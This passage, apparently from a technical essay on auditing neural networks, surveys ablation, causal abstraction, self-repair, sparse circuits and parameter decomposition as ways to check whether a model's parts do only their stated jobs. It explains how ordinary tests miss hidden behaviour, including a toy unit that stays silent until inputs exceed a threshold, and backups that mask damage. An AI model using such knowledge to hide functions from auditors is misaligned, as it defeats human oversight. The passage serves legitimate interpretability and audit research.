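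The motion and colour networks also show how much such a split can leave out. The intact networks got 87.2% of trials right on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace cut motion accuracy to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace cut motion accuracy to 84.6% and colour accuracy to 55.8%. The score is therefore min(0.364, 0.314) − max(0.036, 0.026) ≈ 0.28, which is high for tasks where guessing gets half the answers right. But removing the residual block cut accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so both tasks rely on something outside their own subspaces that an auditor who examined only the two labelled parts would miss.

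The evidence for larger models is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, subspace ablation separates content from style in vision models, and syntax from semantics in language models, but Saha and colleagues tested these models by retrieval. They took an image, found its nearest neighbours within each subspace, and counted how many shared its style or content. In one vision model, Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. With groups of neurons instead of subspaces, the ratio was only 1.1.

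This is a form of selective response. It shows that a linear map can sort the information in the model's activity, but not that the model uses the sorted information separately. The motion and colour directions are a good reason to distinguish these claims, because they predicted so well but had so little effect. Saha and colleagues list as a natural next step a removal test, such as checking whether deleting the content subspace impairs object recognition.

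The method also requires an auditor to specify the two tasks in advance. It can show whether approving bills and scheduling them use separate subspaces, but it won't find a task that nobody specified.

### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Béna and Goodman tested whether dense groups of connections at least encourage a division of labour by building the groups in by hand. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons, each fully connected internally, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. This is close to an ideal case for specialisation, because each module can recognise its own digit and needs to send the other only whether that digit is odd or even.

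They then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. For two equal modules,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0. At p = 0.1 there are about 62 connections in each direction, and Q is 0.9/2.2 ≈ 0.41.

One measure of specialisation used a small extra network, trained to read each digit from one module's activity while the original trained network stayed frozen. The score was 1 if each module revealed its own digit perfectly and the other digit only at chance level, and 0 if both modules revealed both digits equally well. A second measure was based on ablation, and a third on correlations in activity.

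All three measures showed the same pattern. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialised, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) reported a more extreme pattern from an earlier version of the experiment, which used modules of 100 neurons. There was little or no specialisation at Q = 0.35, and two of the three measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules remained.

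These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman did not try other wiring scores. But it is hard to see why a larger, messier network would do better at similar values of Q, which typically count as strong community structure in real networks. An auditor who finds well-separated clusters should not assume that they do separate jobs.

Specialisation in these networks depended on more than wiring. It was stronger when modules had too few neurons to easily recognise both digits, and weaker when the two digits tended to match. In densely linked networks, it also dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a test at an earlier time step would have given a different result.

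The measures also sometimes missed a division of labour. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This is arguably a form of specialisation, but the experimenters were looking for modules that each recognised one digit, so the network scored low because its deciding module had information about both digits.

### Specialised neurons in language models

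The best evidence so far of functional modularity in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models are older and have public weights, but they are general-purpose systems and much larger than the networks in the experiments above.

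Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activation both differs between the versions and affects the answer. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task (about 1,300 to 2,500) and tested the model on another task with those neurons set to the values they had on the other version of each problem.

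Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains. Removing neurons important for language tasks reduced accuracy in the other domains by less than half a percentage point. The contrast between same-domain and different-domain tasks was weakest for social reasoning, where it was not statistically significant.

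The damage to other tasks depends on how many neurons the experimenter removes. In the one model where Han and colleagues tried several cutoffs, removing the top 0.1% lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 across domains, while removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6. The damage also depends on the replacement values. In the same model, swapping in values from the other version of the problem lowered formal reasoning scores by 32.9 points, but setting the neurons to zero lowered them by only 6.2. Damage was larger within domains in all these variations, so the division of labour looks real, but there is no natural boundary between the language part and the reasoning part.

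There is also no one fixed set of neurons for each domain. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average (neurons on both lists as a share of neurons on either), compared with 3.0% across domains. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that targeted damage could isolate circuits for particular language functions, but that the resulting patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

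### From "needed for this" to "does nothing else"

An auditor cannot conclude that the checker only checks approvals just because a developer has shown that removing it stops the agent from recognising approvals and leaves everything else intact. This is true even if all the developer's experiments are sound.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the argument on a system people already understood, a simulated processor that ran old video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. But removing some transistors stopped only one game. Taken at face value, these results mean that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, which together would show a perfect double dissociation.

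Jonas and Kording called this finding grossly misleading because the transistors are not specific to any game. They belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happens to need at a point where the others don't. The experiment could not have identified this function, because adding was not among the behaviours it tested. *Systemic neuropsychology* similarly points out that double dissociations can appear in distributed networks without separable components.

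A milder version of this problem probably affects a lot of work on language models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined attention heads that help a model identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. In a model with 14 million parameters, changing the word's position or part of speech disturbed these heads much more than in a model with 410 million. The smaller model's heads may therefore do some simpler job that disambiguation happens to rely on. The study used only its original sentence pairs to test whether the models needed the heads, so it doesn't show what else the heads do.

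Testing more tasks helps, but it can still miss what a part does. Suppose that 2% of everything a model does depends on some part, and that an auditor ablates the part on 46 randomly chosen tasks. There is about a 39% chance that none of the 46 shows any damage (0.98⁴⁶ ≈ 0.39). Other parts may also compensate for the ablated one and hide damage on the tasks tested. And real test sets are not random samples. Han and colleagues, for example, reasonably kept only tasks that the models could do well, and these would not include a behaviour that a developer wanted to hide.

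A small change to Network 1 shows how wrong the conclusion can be. The changed network has an extra unit, t = max(0, h1 − 1,000), which feeds into yB. If no test input is above 100, h1 never exceeds 200 and t is always zero. Removing h1 then wipes out yA and leaves yB unchanged, and removing h2 does the reverse, so the double dissociation is perfect. But when x1 is 2,000 and x2 isn't negative, h1 adds at least 1,000 to yB through t, even though the test suggested that h1 only computes yA.

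An auditor would never discover this by running more ordinary tasks, but could see it in the wiring, which contains a path from h1 to yB. In a large network, however, nearly every part has some path to nearly every other, so a path is little evidence by itself. The auditor would have to set h1 to values that it does not normally take and check whether yB changes.

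## Modularity as independent response to intervention

Setting h1 to 2,000 in the altered Network 1 makes t equal 1,000 and adds 1,000 to yB, which exposes the connection that ordinary tests did not reveal. This experiment is an intervention, which means that someone sets a quantity inside a system instead of letting the system compute it. In a causally modular system, intervening on one part leaves the other parts' mechanisms unchanged.

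### Structural equations

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The original Network 1 has four of them:

h1 := x1 + x2
h2 := x3 + x4
yA := h1
yB := h2

The sign := means "gets its value from", so each equation works in only one direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables with one such equation, or mechanism, for each. Running the model means starting with the variables that have no causes and working forwards.

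The notation do(h1 = 10) means replacing the equation for h1 with h1 := 10 and rerunning the model. With the earlier inputs x1 = x2 = 3 and x3 = x4 = 1, yA rises from 6 to 10 and yB stays at 2. Someone who observes that yA is 10 can infer that x1 and x2 add up to 10, but setting yA to 10 gives no information about x1 and x2, which are still 3 each.

Intervening on h1 changed the value of yA but not its equation, since yA still copies h1. Causal modularity only requires the other equations to stay the same, even if the values of their variables change a lot.

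### The toaster objection

Philosophers have argued about whether all causal systems are like this. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, treated causes as things people can use to manipulate their effects. On this view, each equation in a correct causal model describes a separate mechanism, so it must be possible to disrupt any one equation while the others stay intact. They used this requirement to defend the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many statistical methods for finding causes. It holds roughly that once someone knows a variable's direct causes, the variable carries no further information about anything except its own effects.

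Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replied that many ordinary mechanisms are not modular. Her example is a toaster in which a lever pushes the rack and breaks an electrical circuit when the toast is done. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster moves the rack without also affecting the circuit. She added that if all causal systems were modular, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused.

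She criticized a slightly different condition, that every effect has its own cause which can set it to any value. She set aside the version in which someone replaces one law and leaves the rest unchanged, though she saw no reason to assume that the right replacement is always possible. The toaster is a problem for this version too, because overriding the rack's mechanism means unbolting it, and it isn't obvious that what remains is the same system.

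Hausman answered that the lever is only part of the cause, because the bolt also helps to move the rack and has no effect on the circuit. Cartwright objected that the bolt belongs to the design that gives the toaster its causal laws, and is not one of the causes operating within it. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, argued that without modularity we cannot say clearly what would have happened if some variable had been different. Cartwright replied that any rule that always gives a yes or no would make the answer clear.

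The argument from modularity to the Markov condition has not held up very well. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in it and reconstructed it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found the argument invalid as stated, though a different formulation of modularity would repair it.

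Cartwright seems right that modularity is not a universal law, but auditors only need to know whether the particular system they are auditing is modular. Her discussion also suggests what to do if it isn't quite. Giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for, and doctors can't change one without changing the other, so they give other patients a dummy pill. If, compared with no treatment, 10 more patients in every hundred recover with the medicine and 4 more recover with the dummy pill, the medicine itself accounts for about 6, provided the two effects add. An auditor whose intervention unavoidably disturbs a second module could sometimes make the same correction.

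### Every network passes, one neuron at a time

A neural network's program computes each activation with a separate equation, so an auditor with access to the program can overwrite any activation without changing the weights or the equations of the other neurons. This is true of Network 1, Network 2 and a network with random weights, so causal modularity at the level of neurons doesn't distinguish a well-organised network from a disorganised one.

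The condition is informative only for larger parts. An auditor of the bill-paying agent wants to override the checker's verdict, not an individual neuron. This is possible only if some group of neurons or some subspace acts as the verdict, so that setting it to "approved" has the effects an approval should have and no others.

Whether a network is modular in this sense depends on the choice of parts, as Network 2 shows. As with removal, setting g1 changes both outputs, but setting the activity along the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes only yA. If we treat this direction and the perpendicular one as the parts, Network 2 has the same equations as Network 1.

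### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might be following, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether interventions on each variable and its corresponding part have matching effects.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a helpful example with two-digit addition. In the algorithm taught at school, a variable records whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91, there is a carry, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. For 18 + 11 = 29 there is none. To test whether part of a network holds this variable:

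1. Run the network on 18 + 11 and save the activity of that part.
2. Run it on 27 + 64, but replace the part's activity with the saved activity.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. Without the carry, the tens digit falls by one and the answer becomes 81.
4. Check whether the network also answers 81.

This swap is an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

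The general definition of an abstraction is a single equation. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

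*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps. An auditor needs something like this because it supplies module boundaries.

In trained networks those sets are rarely sets of neurons, so researchers usually transform the activity first. One example uses Network 2 and the algorithm "add x1 and x2 to get yA; add x3 and x4 to get yB". The main input is (3, 3, 1, 1), and the replacement value comes from the input (5, 0, 2, 2), whose first sum is 5. Swapping only the first sum should give yA = 5 and yB = 2.

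| What is swapped | yA | yB |
|---|---|---|
| First sum in the algorithm | 5 | 2 |
| g1 in Network 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Direction (1, 1) in Network 2 | 5 | 2 |

Distributed alignment search, the standard method, uses gradient descent to find such directions. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of the activity so that the results of swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of neurons fitted this algorithm, but rotating the activity revealed it.

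In causal scrubbing, a related test that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, the researcher makes only swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If a part records only whether there is a carry, then during 27 + 64 it can take its activity from 35 + 48, which also has a carry, and the answer should still be 91. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their activity from any sum. The researcher makes all these swaps at once, over many inputs, and measures how much the network's average performance drops. If the supposed carry part also held the last digit of the answer, the network would answer 93, and performance would fall.

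Both tests normally use activity from real inputs. That keeps the network in states it might actually reach, but it also means neither test would find the hidden unit t unless someone included an input that pushes h1 above 1,000.

### Mappings that fit anything

A rotation is a mild way to redescribe a layer's activity. If researchers may use any reversible transformation, the test becomes uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.

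If every input produces a distinct activity pattern in a layer, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from that pattern. It can also select a pattern that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires after a swap. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to encode the inputs and output the answers.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Language models with random weights can't do this, yet with a flexible mapping their interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. An auditor who relied on that score would have certified that an untrained model was following a sensible algorithm.

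Sutter, Minder and colleagues discuss several restrictions. Researchers can allow only linear mappings if they have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. They can weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, since a simple mapping is less able to perform the computation itself. They can also test the mapping on new kinds of input. In the names task, the flexible mapping scored poorly on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

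Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping would let someone control the network. But they think a good explanation should also let people predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that. The purpose of an audit is to make such predictions, so the minimal sense is of little use to an auditor.

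Linear mappings can also give misleading results. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it alone determines whether the network writes "is" or "are". The second, s, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the network never uses it. A linear mapping can redescribe the layer with p = s and q = n − s, so that n = p + q. For "the man", p = −1 and q = 0. For "the woman", p = 1. Copying p from the second sentence into the first gives n = 1 + 0 = 1, and the network now writes "are" after "the man". This makes p look like a gender variable that controls the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

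*Parasite Features* calls p a parasite feature and reports finding such features in real language models, including one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Rotations had failed to locate a carry variable in this model, but allowing a further linear transformation of two dimensions produced one that controlled the answer under swaps. Deleting those two dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. The paper notes that this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model hardly needed them, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

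### Shared information is not communication

Causal abstraction requires an algorithm to test. An auditor who doesn't have one might still want to know how much one part of a network affects another. A natural first idea is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the value of B reduces uncertainty about C:

I(B;C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values b and c, and the result is in bits. Suppose a network uses one set of neurons to count the ducks in a picture and a separate set to count the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so pictures with more ducks tend to have more shadows. The two sets of neurons therefore share a lot of information, although no signal passes between them.

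Subtracting the information that both sets got from the picture doesn't fix this. The picture determines every activation in the network, so once someone knows the picture, B adds no information about C. The measure would be zero even if B's output fed directly into C.

One proposal from 2022 uses interventions instead. First run the network normally and record how often B takes each value. Then set B to values drawn at those frequencies, regardless of the picture, and see what C does. The measure is

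Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

If B and C each copy the same coin toss, their mutual information is 1 bit. But setting B has no effect on C, so every fraction in the new formula is 1 and every logarithm is 0, which makes the measure 0 bits. If C instead copies B, the measure is 1 bit.

The proposal was supported only by a thought experiment with coin tosses, with no proof or tests on networks, and it left open which values B should take. The formula also has trouble with some simple cases. Suppose B normally copies a coin toss A, and C is an alarm that is 1 whenever B differs from A. In normal operation the alarm never sounds, so P(1) = 0 and the formula divides by zero. If the formula instead uses C's frequencies during the interventions, it gives 0 bits, even though flipping B always flips C. Computing this second version separately for each value of A and then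 averaging gives 1 bit, which seems right, so the idea may be fixable.

### When single interventions mislead

Even a system whose equations are known to be independent can fool someone who intervenes on one part at a time. Take a main part m, a backup b and an output y:

m := 1
b := max(0, 1 − m)
y := m + b

| Intervention | m | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(m = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
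| do(b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(m = 0) and do(b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone leaves y at 1, but removing both takes y to 0. An auditor who tests the parts separately would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters. The system is still perfectly modular in the causal sense, because no equation changed except the ones the auditor overrode.

The auditor's mistake was to claim that removing b has no effect, which is true only while m is working. A claim about how b responds to m, such as b = max(0, 1 − m), stays true whatever happens to m. It can also be combined with other claims. Substituting it into the equation for y gives y = max(m, 1), so y can never fall below 1 while the backup is intact.

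Language models contain many backups of this sort. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that forces a network to cope with missing parts and so might have explained the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after replacing the output of single attention heads, using logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from one token to the next. Possibly 30% of it came from a step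 that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains and hides damage as a backup module would.

The clearest case is in GPT-2 small, where three heads contribute much of the signal for the right name on the task with Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also proved that a backup's activity, its output gradient and the effect of removing it alone can all fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless part.

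It is tempting to picture these heads switching on when the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on, and the equation for b shows what they mean. As m falls from 1 to 0, b rises steadily along the line 1 − m, following the same equation throughout. They looked for such lines in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured the contribution E of other parts further along:

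E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed, while "own" and γ are constants for each part. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A part with a negative slope opposes the main signal in the normal model and stops doing so when the signal is removed. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well.

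This result comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the parts were chosen because their weights pointed to words about truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not generalise. But it fits the GPT-2 result, where the "backup" heads were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed anything. If it holds more widely, it would help auditors, because they can measure a fixed relationship in advance.

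The latest measurements also suggest that the problem is common. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from later components changing their contributions. Compensation also appeared when the experimenters stored the weights at lower precision without removing anything. All these models are far smaller than the best current ones, and it is still unknown how much the largest models repair themselves.

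Nobody has a short formula like y = max(m, 1) for a real network, so an auditor has to remove parts in combination. With 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to try, so the auditor would have to search for the most damaging combinations. Gong and colleagues' method needs far fewer runs, about two per part, because it tests each remaining part only with a chosen set of parts present and with that set removed. But the auditor must already know which set to remove.

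## Whether parts found inside trained networks pass the causal test

An auditor who wants to remove or override parts of a network must first identify them, and neurons, attention heads and densely connected groups have all proved unreliable choices. Two lines of research offer alternatives. One trains networks with so few connections that people can trace them by hand. The other splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into a sum of simple pieces. Both aim for faithful descriptions, meaning ones that match the network's computation as well as its outputs on the test data.

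### Training networks with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can use only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

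They then looked for circuits, which are sets of units and the connections between them that together do a task. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which units to keep. It froze every other unit at its average activation over the training data and minimised a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of units kept. The target task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

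The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. It depends on attention, in which a head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
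2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is constant, so it always looks for the opening mark and copies its type.
3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. An auditor could realistically trace the other 32 to find out what else these parts do, but doing the same in a dense network would be hopeless.

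Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and ablating only the circuit ruined it.

A circuit for counting brackets provided a better test. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects whether it is inside a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If so, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model miss the outer bracket. The unpruned model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the circuit predicted a mistake on inputs that nobody had used to find it.

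Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions, but going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable remains difficult.

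Deleting weights from a trained model takes less compute, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that deleting weights made a vision transformer's weights more modular but its circuits larger.

### Small circuits that the full model doesn't use

In February 2026, a replication on models trained on simple English stories found that sparse models do usually have smaller circuits, but on one of its three tasks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. It also found that the full models often did not use the circuits that pruning had identified.

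One check replaced a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, with a nonsense one, choosing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task needed about 10 units.

Deleting parts of a network can give it a new ability because the network contains many signals that normally cancel out or have little effect. A search over thousands of units can delete whichever ones block the target answer. The rescaling step before the output, which can hide the damage from removing a head, also helps deletions produce new abilities. With the rescaling frozen at its original values, circuits became much larger.

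Some units also behaved differently in the circuits than in the full model. One unit was negative on women's names in its circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended back to the name. An auditor who read these circuits would have described computations that the full model does not perform.

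The most worrying result for an auditor is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs. One task used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model did not rely on it, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even on same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

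These results don't refute Gao and colleagues' main claim. The replication mostly set deleted units to zero instead of their average, and its author later thought that averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. The author also concluded that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Still, an auditor needs more than a small circuit that gets the right answers. The bracket circuit deserves more trust because of the prediction it yielded about the full model.

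### Testing one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is not to prune. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. A typical rule is "the current word is *import* or *from*".

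To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the rule has recovered 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else only brings the loss down to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. The score is

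min(recovery where the rule applies, 1 − recovery everywhere else)

which is 0.9 here. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
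| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports a share of 12% to 31% for sparse models, but the strictest test gives 10% to 15%. That is still far more than in the dense models. Because no pruning is involved, the difference is fairly good evidence that sparse training itself makes the parts easier to understand.

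The method has limits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also removed weights one at a time, so a weight with a backup could look unimportant. Most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, though some might pass if the rules could express more than simple facts about nearby words.

### Splitting the weights into components

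Parameter decomposition works on ordinary dense networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version, developed mainly at the AI company Goodfire. It splits each weight matrix W into many simple components and a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component c measures how much of its input lies along one direction, v_c, and outputs that amount along another direction, u_c. Δ is whatever the components leave out, so the components and Δ always add up exactly to the original weights.

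Network 2 shows why this could help. Its first weight matrix, which produces the mixed units g1 and g2, is the sum of two components, one for each of the jobs that no experiment on single units could separate. The first component reads x1 + x2 and writes along (1, 1)/√2, and the second reads x3 + x4 and writes along (1, −1)/√2.

Many other splits add up to the same matrix, such as one component for g1 and one for g2. The method chooses between them by searching for components that can often be removed without changing the network's output. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the component that reads x1 + x2 reads zero, so removing it changes nothing. But g1 and g2 are both nonzero on that input, so a split by units would need both components. If every input used both sums, the method would have no basis for choosing the split by sums over the split by units.

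To decide what the network can do without, a second neural network assigns each component a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every token. The method then partly removes the less important components by multiplying each one by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is any number from 0 to 1. If g_c = 1, then m_c = 1 and the component stays as it is. If g_c = 0, then m_c = r_c, and the component may be fully present, completely absent or anything in between. Δ always has an importance of 0. Whatever values r takes, the network's output should stay about the same.

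Changes in the output are measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(token) ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

P is the original network's probability for each possible next token, and Q is the altered network's. The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | KL when r is random | 0.5 |
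| Adversarial removal | KL for the most damaging r that a search can find | 0.5 |
| Importance | Σ_c g_c^p, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ_c g_c^p log₂(1 + s_c), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the importance loss more like a count of the components in use. In the frequency loss, s_c is the sum of g_c^p over all tokens in the batch. This loss is higher when one component matters half the time than when two each matter a quarter of the time, so it encourages the method to split a component that does two unrelated jobs.

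Going by its stated dimensions, the network that assigns importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model in the main experiment. It only decides which components to protect, and the output has to stay about the same whether the unprotected ones are present or absent. Its size therefore shouldn't cause the problem with flexible mappings, which can do the computation themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues also report the loss with only the important components switched on, but they don't train on it, because a decomposition could easily score well on it without capturing the original computation.

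### Why the worst combination matters

Removing all the seemingly unimportant components at once isn't a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose an output is 1 + a + b, where a = 5 and b = −5. Removing both a and b leaves the output at 1, so both seem irrelevant. But removing only a gives −4, and removing only b gives 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. Someone could invent a component for each text in the data that produces the right output for that text alone, then add one more component to make the sum equal the original weights. With only that text's component switched on, the output would always be correct, but the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The any-combination standard rules this out, because switching on components that belong to other texts would spoil the output.

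The standard also gives an auditor a way to combine findings. Suppose the set of components S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ explains the output on x₂. The auditor would like one set that explains both, namely every component in S₁ or S₂. On x₁, the extra components from S₂ are all unimportant, so keeping them while removing everything else is one of the combinations the standard covers. The same is true in reverse for x₂. Therefore, writing f(x | S) for the output when only the components in S are present,

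f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

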